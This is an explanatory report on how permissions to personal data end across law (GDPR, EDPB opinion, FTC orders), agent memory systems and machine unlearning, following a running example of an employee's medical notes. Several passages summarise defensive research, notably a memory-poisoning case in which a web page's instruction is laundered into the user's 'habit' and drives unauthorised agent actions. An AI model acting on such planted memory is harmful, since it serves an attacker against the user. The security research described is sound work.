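Article 17 extends the duty to stored data. An organisation must erase personal data when the person withdraws the consent that the processing relied on and no other legal ground applies. It must also erase data that it no longer needs for the purpose it collected them for, which covers a grant that runs out. Exceptions include data that the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The GDPR counts storage as processing, so keeping the data without using them isn't enough to comply.

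Both articles apply only to personal data. The summary of Ana's notes clearly qualifies, but a company could argue that a model contains only numbers. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, to settle the question. In response, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

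A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of an ordinary query producing such data, even by accident. Authorities must decide this case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

The Enron models, which reproduced many of the phone numbers in their training data, would probably fail. Their operator could reply that the experimenters had prompted them with the exact text that precedes each number in that data. An authority would then have to judge how likely an outsider is to have that text.

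The opinion next considers what happens if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully:

| Situation | The EDPB's answer |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data, and the developer uses it | Authorities decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful |
| The model retains personal data, and another organisation uses it | Authorities consider whether that organisation properly checked how the developer had trained the model |
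| The developer has made the model anonymous, and using it involves no personal data | The GDPR doesn't apply to its use, so the unlawful training shouldn't affect it |

The second row resembles the problem of Dr Phil, because a new recipient can't simply ignore how the intermediary got the information. The last row comes close to treating lessons as permanently released, provided that nobody can recover the personal data behind them.

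This part of the opinion covers training that was unlawful from the start, not lawful training on data for which permission later ended. The test for anonymity applies in both cases. If Ana's information remains in a model, her employer needs a legal ground to keep or use that model after her grant ends. If the model is anonymous, Article 17 doesn't apply to it, even if her information still influences what it does.

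*The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025) explains that national authorities must take the "utmost account" of the opinion in specific cases, and that a binding decision may follow. The authorities still choose the remedy, which must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate, so two people with similar complaints may get different results.

### Proposed changes to EU law

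The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on amending the GDPR's rules for AI. This reversed their earlier position. In a draft dated 15 April, they had opposed letting companies train AI on personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

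KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the new position would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest both to develop and to operate AI. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, but they wouldn't need consent. Withdrawing consent would then matter less, because withdrawal doesn't affect processing that never relied on consent. People would instead have to use the right to object in Article 21, which would apply whatever legal ground the company used. As Article 21 now stands, a company can often override an objection if it shows compelling legitimate grounds.

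The position treats health data and other sensitive information more strictly. Training material could include such data only incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This fallback resembles the rule for a forgetful observer because it limits what the system supplies but lets the information remain inside. The fallback wouldn't help Ana's employer, which used her medical notes deliberately, and it wouldn't prevent a model from acting on sensitive information without disclosing it.

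None of this is law yet. KIberblick reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, and the campaign group noyb calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. So under its text, authorities would still have to decide whether a given model contains personal data.

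### Model deletion in the United States

US regulators have gone further in ordering companies to destroy what they made from data. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, to delete the data and any algorithms or equations that originated even partly from it.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, received a similar order in 2021. It had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them, and it had used users' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC required it to delete the retained photos and the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 a settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

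For these orders, it is enough that the company used the data to build the model, even if no one could extract a photo or a child's weight from it. This resembles the rule that a model takes on the labels of all its training documents, but the FTC's reason was to stop companies from profiting from data they had collected or kept unlawfully. Each order binds only the company concerned and doesn't give people a general right to have a model deleted when their permission ends.

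The two systems therefore leave different gaps. The FTC's orders can reach a model that contains no recoverable personal data, but only after a company has broken the law. The GDPR covers permissions that were valid and then ended, but it no longer applies once a model is anonymous.

If the GDPR applies to Ana's employer, the law is fairly clear about what the assistant made from her notes. The summary and the habit of keeping certain days free are personal data because they relate to her. An adapter trained only on her sessions is very unlikely to count as anonymous. The employer must erase all three unless it has another legal ground, though it can probably keep its ordinary record of the leave she took. The law would be much less clear if the employer had also used her notes to train a model on thousands of employees' files. An authority would then have to decide whether anyone could still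 get her information out of that model.

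## Withdrawing information from an agent's memory

To erase what Ana's assistant made from her medical notes, her employer must first find it all. An agent's memory usually has several layers. It starts with records, such as messages and documents, which a model condenses into summaries and short facts about the user. The software may also cache the results of searches and other tool calls to avoid repeating them. When a task goes well, the agent can save the steps as a skill, which is a written procedure or piece of code it can reuse.

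Deleting a record doesn't delete what the agent made from it. In an example from *Forget the Lineage* (2026), Alice tells her agent the code for her door. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and saves the code as a separate fact. If Alice later deletes her message, the code is still in the summary, the saved fact and her profile. It may also be in the search index and last night's backup.

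Skills can carry information further still, because an agent may learn new skills from tasks in which it used old ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which harmful skills had worsened an agent's performance. Removing those skills restored little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them restored more, but not all of it.

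### Marking a record as revoked

Many memory systems mark outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so that someone can later check what the agent had in memory on a given date. This is called soft revocation. A marked record stops influencing the agent only if the software checks the mark when it fetches memories.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested how five memory systems handle revoked policies: Graphiti, Zep (which uses Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee. In each of nine scenarios, they stored a revoked policy that permitted something harmful and a current policy that forbade it. One revoked policy, for example, let staff send personal data to outside vendors. They then asked an ordinary question and gave whatever the memory system returned to a model, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran each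 scenario ten times with each of nine models, for a total of 810 trials per system.

They stored the policies in two ways. In the direct tests, they wrote both records themselves and marked the old one as revoked. In the plain-text tests, they supplied ordinary prose about the change and left the system to work out what it had revoked. Revocation failed in three ways:

| What went wrong | Where it happened |
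|---|---|
| The system never recorded the revocation | cognee, langmem and mem0, in the plain-text tests |
| The system recorded it but hid the mark from the application | Zep |
| The system showed the mark but returned the record anyway | Graphiti, and mem0 with a non-default setting |

Graphiti and the altered mem0 returned both policies in every scenario and ranked the revoked one first. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0. Shen and colleagues attribute the ranking to wording, since the revoked policies tended to sound more absolute and similarity searches favour absolute wording. But they wrote the policies themselves, so real policies might not show the same pattern.

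The models received only the text of the two policies, with no dates or marks, and couldn't tell which was current. More capable models were therefore no safer as a group. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, and the lowest and highest rates both came from the cheaper, faster models. An instruction to disregard superseded facts reduced the average rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%. Removing marked records before the model read anything reduced it to zero in 1,620 trials.

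By default, mem0 removes expired records, and it caused no unsafe actions in the direct tests. The paper's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is therefore too strong. But for mem0 to do this, somebody has to supply the expiry date. In the plain-text tests, it recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios, while Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six.

Filtering out marked records can also come too late. In further tests on Graphiti, an agent that had followed the revoked policy saved its decision as a new memory. The filter removed the policy but not the new memory. Later agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs when the application saved decisions word for word, and in 7.5% to 12.8% when Graphiti's own software processed the decisions and kept few of them.

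Asking another agent to review the decision didn't help much, because the reviewer searched the same memory. When no filter was in place and the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of cases.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks records on their way from the memory to the agent. It first withholds any marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs that conflict on the same subject, for example by giving different amounts, and withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version inferred this from the order of the search results. With one system, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

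The finished guard caught all 30 revoked records in the direct tests, where it could read the marks. In the plain-text tests it caught 4 of Zep's 14 revoked records, because Zep splits a policy into several facts and revokes only some of them. It also wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records across the plain-text tests. It prevented every unsafe action with mem0, but slightly increased their number with cognee and Graphiti.

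Looking for conflicts works when someone has replaced a policy, but not when a permission has expired. When Ana's grant ends, no newer fact contradicts her diagnosis, so the guard would need an end date on the record. Where the GDPR requires erasure, marking the record isn't enough.

### Withdrawing everything made from a source

A more thorough approach traces a source to everything the agent made from it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) represents memory as a provenance graph, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the agent used the first to make the second. When someone deletes a source, the software follows the arrows and withdraws every item it reaches. After withdrawing them all, it tries to rebuild some of them from the information that remains.

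Withdrawing affected items before repairing them matters because repairs take time. In one test, skipping the withdrawal cut the repair time by about half but left every affected item in use while the repairs ran.

Suppose Ana's assistant wrote a planning summary from her medical notes and the company's leave policy. It then used the summary to make a routine for filing leave requests and a template for telling colleagues about absences. When the operator deletes the notes, the software withdraws the summary, the routine and the template. The leave policy stays because it didn't come from the notes.

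The software can now write a new summary from the leave policy alone, and new versions of the routine and the template from that summary. Each repair has a value *w* and a cost *c*, and the software chooses the set with the highest total of *w* − λ*c*, where λ is the weight the operator gives to cost. It can't choose an item without also choosing any withdrawn items needed to make it. With λ = 0.3, as in the main experiments, and invented values and costs:

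| Item to rebuild | Needs | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Leave policy | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Routine | New summary | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Template | New summary | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |

Rebuilding nothing scores 0, and rebuilding only the summary scores −0.5. Rebuilding the summary and the routine is the best choice, with a score of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for rebuilding all three items. If the software evaluated each item separately, it would leave out the summary because of its negative score, and it couldn't rebuild the routine without the summary.

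Listing every combination becomes impossible in a large memory. Zhao and colleagues show that the choice is equivalent to a minimum-cut problem, which means finding the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Fast, exact methods exist for solving this problem. The software then tests each rebuilt item and returns it to use only if it passes.

Zhao and colleagues tested deletions, corrections and changes to tools on two benchmarks, ToolBench and MemoryArena. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items usable, and at least 92.4% of later actions relied on invalid information. With a complete provenance graph, their method left 0% usable. That result follows from the design, since the software withdraws everything it can trace. (Withdrawing stored items doesn't remove information from a model's weights, which requires other methods.)

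After a deletion, the method restored only 22.4% of the repairable items on ToolBench and 5.1% on MemoryArena. Attempting every possible repair restored only 24.6% and 5.5%, so choosing repairs better would barely have helped. After a correction, when the software had a replacement for the faulty source, the method restored 45.1% and 33.1%.

On MemoryArena, stored records and final answers usually couldn't be recreated without the deleted source. This is partly the right outcome when the aim is to end a permission, since an item that can't exist without Ana's notes shouldn't outlast her grant. But an organisation that ends many permissions this way can expect to lose much of what its agents have learned.

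### Recording every source

The 0% figure depends on the software having recorded every influence. In Ana's example, if the link from the notes to the summary is missing, the software withdraws only the notes, and the summary, the routine and the template stay in use. When Zhao and colleagues deleted links at random, 17.7% of the affected items remained usable with 1% of links missing, and 61.8% with 5% missing.

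Because anything in a prompt may influence what a model writes, the system in *Forget the Lineage* records everything in the prompt as a source. It encrypts each memory with a key computed from the keys of its sources. Destroying a source's key makes every memory descended from it permanently unreadable, even in a backup the operator has forgotten.

This rule can erase far more than the user intended. If a summary draws on *n* messages and the user deletes a random 1% of all messages, the chance that the summary loses at least one source is

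1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Forgetting 1% of messages should erase about 4% of derived memories if each draws on 4 messages, and 73% if each draws on 130. Lin and colleagues measured similar losses in ten long conversations. Forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories when a model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Before any rebuilding, the accuracy score for later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the short extracts. These results favour making memories from small pieces, at least for answering questions about past conversations.

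Even a complete provenance graph doesn't cover clues that came from elsewhere. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts in three memory systems by deleting the messages that disclosed each fact, along with everything derived from them. The assistants then answered fewer questions about the facts. But when the experimenters gave a model the related items still in memory, it could work out 85% to 99% of the facts. Even after another model looked for further evidence to delete, 39% to 76% were still recoverable.

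Ana's assistant might likewise infer her diagnosis from a request for directions to an oncology clinic rather than from her notes. Whether it may use that inference depends on why she asked for directions, not on the permission she gave for her notes.

*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) measures what a deletion leaves behind by comparing an agent that received some information and then deleted it with one that never received it. Deleting only the source could leave recoverable information in summaries. Removing or rebuilding every summary that used the source left nothing that the test could recover. However, the benchmark had complete records of where each summary came from, so this result is a best case.

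### Passing limits on to derived memory

An operator can also attach limits to a memory when the agent creates it, so that the operator doesn't have to trace every copy later. Under the inheritance rule in *ClawMMU*, an item made from several sources gets the lowest authority of any of them, and the agent may use the item only where it may use all of its sources. The model also counts as a source with the lowest authority, because an attacker's text may have influenced what the model wrote. Only the owner can raise an item's authority.

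Every item has a revocation counter that starts at zero. When the agent makes a summary, the software copies the current counters of all the summary's direct and indirect sources into its label. Suppose the counter on Ana's notes is 0 when the assistant summarises them. On 1 April the operator revokes the notes, which raises their counter to 1. The next time the assistant retrieves the summary, the software compares the recorded 0 with the current 1 and rejects the label.

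This works on copies the operator never found. It also works after someone restores an old backup, because the software keeps the current counters outside the backups. But the summary's text remains in storage. After rejecting the label, the software treats the summary like newly arrived content, and *ClawMMU* doesn't guarantee that readable content stays confidential. The design would therefore be better at stopping a payment based on a revoked invoice than at hiding a diagnosis. Its designers haven't built or tested it yet.

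Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, built and tested a similar rule for authority, which they call non-amplification. If a claim in memory rests on sources *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, then

authority(claim) ≤ min{authority(*o*₁), …, authority(*o*ₙ)}.

The rule allows an exception only if the platform has recorded the user's approval for that action and target. In their example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a workflow, and the agent summarizes this as the user's habit. Under the rule, the memory keeps the low authority of a web page, and the software blocks any risky action that depends on it. The rule would also have prevented the error that Cerruti and colleagues observed, in which a purchasing record widened an approver's permission.

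Without the rule, memories written by the open model Qwen2.5-14B led to the unauthorised action in 93.3% of 30 synthetic attacks. With the rule, no attack succeeded and all 12 legitimate actions went ahead. The rule also blocked every unauthorised action in a test based on 3,680 web pages.

These results depend on accurate records. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the user approvals, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 11.2% when they lowered 10% of the risk ratings. With 20% of the provenance missing, the software still blocked every attack but allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. An approval can in principle have an expiry date, but the experiments used only yes-or-no approvals.

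### Checking the audience before using a memory

Both rules mainly limit what a memory can make an agent do. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, instead limits who may be present when the agent uses it. The software labels each memory with the people who were in the conversation it came from. If *A* is that audience and *V* is the set of people in the current conversation, the memory may enter the prompt only if

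*V* ⊆ *A*,

which means that everyone now present was also in the original audience.

If Ana, Ben and Carla discuss a budget, the assistant may use its memory of the discussion when Ana talks to Ben alone, but not in a chat that includes Dev. If the software can't tell who is present, it allows only public memories. An attacker who plants a false memory can't widen its audience, because the software sets the audience from the list of participants, not from the memory's text.

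In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered a prompt, and the assistant still received every fact it was allowed to use. Liu points out that the absence of leaks follows from the rule itself. The test therefore mainly shows that the software applied the rule correctly in those scenarios.

One part of the system combined facts from several conversations into a summary of each person or project, without recording which conversation each fact came from. The software couldn't check those facts one by one, so it withheld the whole summary from everyone except the assistant's owner.

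The rule correctly excludes newcomers. Dr Phil, who joined the hospital after a patient had left, was never in the audience and would get nothing. But the rule doesn't end anyone's access, because someone who was in the audience in March still belongs to it in April. It also doesn't limit what a memory is used for, since Ana is in the audience of every memory when she is alone with her assistant.

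### Deleting memories in Claude and ChatGPT

Popular assistants offer simpler controls. The terms below are from Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of August 2026, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026.

| What the user does | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | Memories made from the chat remain | A separate saved memory may remain |
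| Deletes a memory | The memory goes | The memory goes, but past chats still mention the information |
| Turns memory off | The user can pause it, which keeps existing memories, or reset it, which deletes them all | Past chats remain, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again |

Claude's older memory system, which some business customers still had in August, kept one summary of a user's chats and removed deleted chats from it within 24 hours. The newer system saves separate topics during the conversation, so Claude can use a new fact in the next chat, but a user who wants to remove something must delete both the chat and the memory. Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation* adds that a deleted chat leaves the company's own systems within 30 days, but that limit doesn't apply to memories made from it.

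By default, Claude doesn't save memories about health or other sensitive subjects. A user can allow them, and if the user later reverses that setting, Claude removes the sensitive memories it has saved. Reversing the setting comes closer to ending a permission than deleting a chat does, although it applies to a whole category of memories rather than a single source.

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that to remove a saved memory, they should delete both the memory and the chat in which they first shared the information. They must also remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. An option called "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but deletes nothing, so it resembles soft revocation. Disconnecting an app such as Gmail stops future access, but chats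 that already used the app's data remain, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*.

ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalised answer, which helps users find what to delete, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Ding and colleagues reviewed the public documentation for several assistants and found that it rarely lets users see which memories came from which others. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a control that deletes everything made from one chat.

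Some developer tools already do part of the work of withdrawing information. Lin and colleagues describe Zep Agent Skills, which records the past runs that support each part of a skill. If someone deletes one of those runs, the software removes the skill from search results until it is repaired.

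## Removing information from a model's weights

An operator can delete a memory, but what a model learns isn't stored as a separate item in its weights. Ana's adapter is an easy case, because it was trained only on her sessions and her employer can switch it off. Removal is much harder when the same weights were trained on many people's data, or when later training built on what the model learned from one of them. Unlearning means changing such a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

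### Three standards of removal

Ideally, removing data would leave the company with the model it would have had without that data. But training involves chance, so two runs on the same records usually give different weights, and many models fit that description. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore call unlearning exact if training on all the records and then unlearning Ana's gives every possible model the same probability as training without hers from the start.

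This standard, like the definition of access control for separate adapters, covers how a source influences the model, not whether it knows a given fact. A retrained model may still learn Ana's diagnosis from a colleague's email.

Retraining without the data meets this standard by definition. A weaker standard, statistical closeness, allows the probabilities to differ from those of retraining by a limited factor. The bound resembles the one in differential privacy, but it applies to the model after a removal. Bourtoule and colleagues judged that the proofs available in 2019 suited simple models, such as linear regression, better than deep neural networks.

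The weakest standard is passing behavioural tests, in which the operator checks that the model does badly on questions about the removed data and still does well on others. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, concludes that a pass is evidence of removal only for the conditions and times tested. The model may still contain the information but no longer output it in reply to ordinary questions.

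### Retraining one part at a time

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact unlearning with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). A company using SISA divides its training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. When someone withdraws a record, the company retrains only the model for that shard. It also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the record was added.

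Suppose the company has *N* records in *S* shards and collects *K* requests before acting on them. Leaving slices aside, the expected number of records it must train on again is

*N*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ) − *K*.

With a million records split into 20 shards, one deletion request means retraining on about 50,000 records. Ten requests mean retraining on about 401,000, because they will probably fall in several shards. Sixty requests mean retraining on about 954,000, almost as many as starting again. In the experiments, too, the savings disappeared at about three requests per shard.

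With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests. The share of photographs with the right label among the top five guesses fell by about 19 points, because each model was trained on too few examples of each kind of object. Starting from a model trained on public images reduced such losses considerably. Training separate adapters on a public base model involves a similar compromise between accuracy and ease of removal.

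The guarantee is also limited to deletion requests that don't depend on the models the company has published, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains. It doesn't cover a request from someone who wants her data deleted because a model revealed her phone number. The paper extends the guarantee to such requests by changing how the company assigns records to shards.

### Changing the weights directly

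Few companies would train a large language model as 20 weaker ones. Most research therefore starts from the finished model and adjusts it briefly, looking for weights θ that minimise

ℓ_forget(θ) + λ ℓ_retain(θ).

The first term is low when the model has lost the unwanted data, the second is low when the model still performs well on other data, and λ sets the balance between them.

The methods differ mainly in the first term. Gradient ascent raises the model's prediction error on the unwanted data, but this often ruins the model's writing in general. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the data as answers to avoid, and pushes less hard against each one as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Representation misdirection (RMU) steers the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction and keeps its activations on other text close to their original values.

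In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using questions about hazardous biology, and found that multiple-choice tests overstated success. In one example, NPO and RMU each changed the model's choice from the right answer to a wrong one. When asked to answer in its own words, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote a sentence unrelated to the question. Both passed the multiple-choice test, but neither behaved like a model that had never read the material, which would probably have given a fluent wrong answer.

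### Whether removed content comes back

Fan and colleagues then trained the unlearned models further. Removed knowledge returned after training on the same subject and, to a lesser extent, after training on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. The first result is hard to interpret without a comparison model that had never seen the data, since any model can learn from text about a subject. The second result is stronger evidence against removal, because mathematics problems can't teach biology, so the knowledge was most likely still in the weights.

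Most of the methods designed to resist further training resisted it better than the other methods. But one of them, TAR, also removed much of the model's general ability to answer in its own words.

Compressing a model can also bring back removed information. Companies often round a model's weights to store each one in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

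They attribute this to how little these methods change the weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning moves another from 0.32 to 0.29. With 4 bits, the rounding steps are 0.8/8 = 0.1 apart, so both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the steps are 0.8/128 = 0.00625 apart, so the two values stay distinct.

Results since then have been mixed. Fan and colleagues removed a set of books from a model and scored how well it answered questions about them, and about related material it was supposed to keep:

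| Method | Removed books, full precision | Removed books, 8 bits | Removed books, 4 bits | Kept material, full precision | Kept material, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 | 55.31 | 48.79 |
| RMU | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 | 59.55 | 25.84 |

NPO's forgetting largely failed when the model was compressed to 4 bits. RMU's forgetting seemed to improve, but the model also lost more than half its score on the material it was meant to keep, so compression had probably just damaged it. On the biology questions, compression did not bring back any removed knowledge with either method. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes a similarly misleading result with gradient ascent, whose forgetting appeared to survive compression only because the model had become almost useless.

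Some newer unlearning methods hold up better when the model is compressed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method kept recall of removed news articles and books low at 4 bits, while the method in *TULIP* (2026) withstood compression to 8 bits but weakened at 4. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) makes forgetting more durable by adding noise to the most sensitive weights during unlearning. Removed content therefore does not inevitably return, but an operator needs to test the compressed model that people will use.

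Such checks are still uncommon. Xu and colleagues examined nine prominent studies of language models and agents for their survey. Six had no suitable test of whether removal lasted through later changes, and the other three had only partial ones. The survey also describes a case in which researchers removed 100 items from a medical assistant's memory and weights. Afterwards, a search of its memory returned none of them, which on its own would have suggested complete success, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. General medical knowledge may account for some of those answers.

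### Why subtracting the original update isn't enough

If a company saved a model's weights before and after the model learned some private information, the company could subtract the difference to remove that information. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) shows why this goes wrong if the company has trained the model again since.

In Sweeney's setting, a model first learns general skills, then private facts, and finally a safety policy that includes refusing requests about those facts. The target is the model that the same safety training would have produced without the private facts.

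Each training step adjusts the weights by an amount that depends on their current values. A model trained on the secrets responds differently to the safety examples from one that wasn't, so training adjusts its weights differently. Over many steps, the difference between the two models' weights can shrink in some directions and grow in others, until it may no longer match the update that added the secrets.

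Let *a* be the weights before the model learned the private facts, *u* the update from learning them, and *T* the safety training, which turns starting weights into final ones. The company has *T*(*a* + *u*) and wants *T*(*a*). To first order,

*T*(*a* + *u*) ≈ *T*(*a*) + *Ju*,

where the matrix *J* describes how a small change in the starting weights alters the final ones. The company should therefore subtract *Ju*, not *u*. The remaining error is at most proportional to the square of the size of *u*, so halving the update cuts that limit to a quarter.

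Take a model with only two weights. Learning the secrets adds *u* = (1, 0), and safety training carries this to *Ju* = (0.8, 0.5). If the target is (2, 3), the company has (2.8, 3.5):

| What the company subtracts | Result | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| The original update, (1, 0) | (1.8, 3.5) | (−0.2, 0.5) |
| 0.8 of the original update, (0.8, 0) | (2, 3.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| The carried update, (0.8, 0.5) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |

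No multiple of (1, 0) can correct the second weight. The missing part is *r* = *Ju* − *u* = (−0.2, 0.5), which Sweeney calls the process sidecar.

To estimate *Ju*, the company runs the safety training again from *a* − *u* and takes half the difference between the existing model and the result. If the extra run ended at (1.2, 2.5), half the difference would be (0.8, 0.5).

Sweeney then subtracts λ*u* + γ*r* from the existing model. The formula has λ = γ = 1, but the experiments tested 24 combinations of values. A fixed rule kept the combinations that both made the secrets hard to identify and preserved the model's skills and refusals, then chose the one that produced the strongest refusals on validation examples. The rule never used the target model.

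### What the sidecar experiments found

In each trial, a model learned 64 invented codes linked to projects, then learned to refuse requests about the projects. Sweeney ran 20 trials on each of three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Refusal scores ran from 0 for the unedited model to 1 for the target. The sidecar edit scored higher than plain subtraction in all 60 paired comparisons, by an average of 0.33 to 0.44 depending on the model. It also did better in all 70 trials of a repeat with new data, including 10 on a model with 8 billion parameters.

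These gains were in refusal, while secrecy was about the same after either edit. A test that ranked the real codes against decoys scored about 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Plain subtraction would have protected someone whose permission had ended about equally well. The operator benefits by being able to remove the secrets and keep more of the safety training. Gradient ascent also made the secrets harder to extract, but it wrecked the refusals, with scores between −15 and −55 across the settings tried on two of the models.

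The formula is better at explaining why subtraction fails than at predicting the best repair. In the 20 original trials on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rule chose γ = 2 in 14 trials and γ = −0.5 in six, but never the formula's value of 1. Sweeney attributes this to curvature, which a first-order formula ignores. The rule's preference for strong refusal may also contribute, because the strongest refusal isn't necessarily the closest to the target.

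The method also requires the company to have kept the weights from before and after the private training, along with the data and settings for the safety training. The weights from after the private training contain the secrets, so the company must store another copy of the secrets to be able to remove them later. With the same materials, the company could instead run the safety training from *a* and get the target itself, which would take one run, as the sidecar does. Sweeney replies that an edit preserves features of the model already in use, but the target in these experiments comes from the same safety data in the same order. For a single later round of training, rerunning it looks like the better choice.

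The tests used small models, adapters and synthetic secrets. Sweeney leaves open what happens with several withdrawn sources, repeated safety training or determined attempts at extraction. Even the target model learned from refusal examples that named the projects. If a company trained a model to refuse questions about Ana's diagnosis, removing her notes in this way would leave the refusals in place, and they suggest that she has one.

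### Leaving the data out from the start

Teaching a model information it never learned is much harder than restoring information that was removed from its weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to hazardous biology. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents. In one version, the filter removed all of them, about 8% of the main training set. In another, a small classifier screened the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored some. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

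The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after training.

Once a model has learned from the data, filtering helps only if the company trains a new model. Someone also has to recognise the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole subject and accepted the loss of some harmless documents. Finding every document that reveals one person's diagnosis could be harder, because some may not name the illness.

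The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. This ability is a weakness in a model that anyone can download, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running its own model could use it to give trusted users access to a restricted database. The same arrangement suits permissions that expire. Ana's employer could have kept her notes out of training and let the assistant retrieve them until 31 March.

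### What proof a person could be given

Suppose Ana's employer had trained a shared model on her notes and now told her it had removed them from the model. It could show her test results, but someone would have to keep her information to write the questions, and a pass would cover only those questions. A test can also wrongly indicate that information remains. Xu and colleagues cite work in which an attack made models produce text they had never learned, so a test needs comparison strings that were never in the training data.

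Inspecting the weights wouldn't settle the matter either, because different training data can produce the same weights and the same data can produce different ones, as Bourtoule and colleagues note. The evidence therefore has to concern how the company made the model. For SISA, that evidence is the training procedure, which guarantees exact unlearning if the company followed it correctly. Bourtoule and colleagues assume the company is honest.

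An independent auditor could replace some of that trust by checking the training records and repeating the run. But an exact match may be impossible because training on many processors at once can introduce small random differences. Sweeney also wants audit logs that tie each edit to the training it is meant to reverse. Such a log could show that the company made the edit, but not that the edit removed all of the data's influence.

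A company can therefore offer the best assurance now available for a large language model by retraining it without the data or going back to an earlier copy that was never trained on the data. Ana would still have to trust the company's records or an auditor. None of the approximate methods tested here comes with a proof that her notes no longer affect the model. Releasing both the old and new versions could even harm her, since Xu and colleagues report that comparing two versions can reveal what the company removed.

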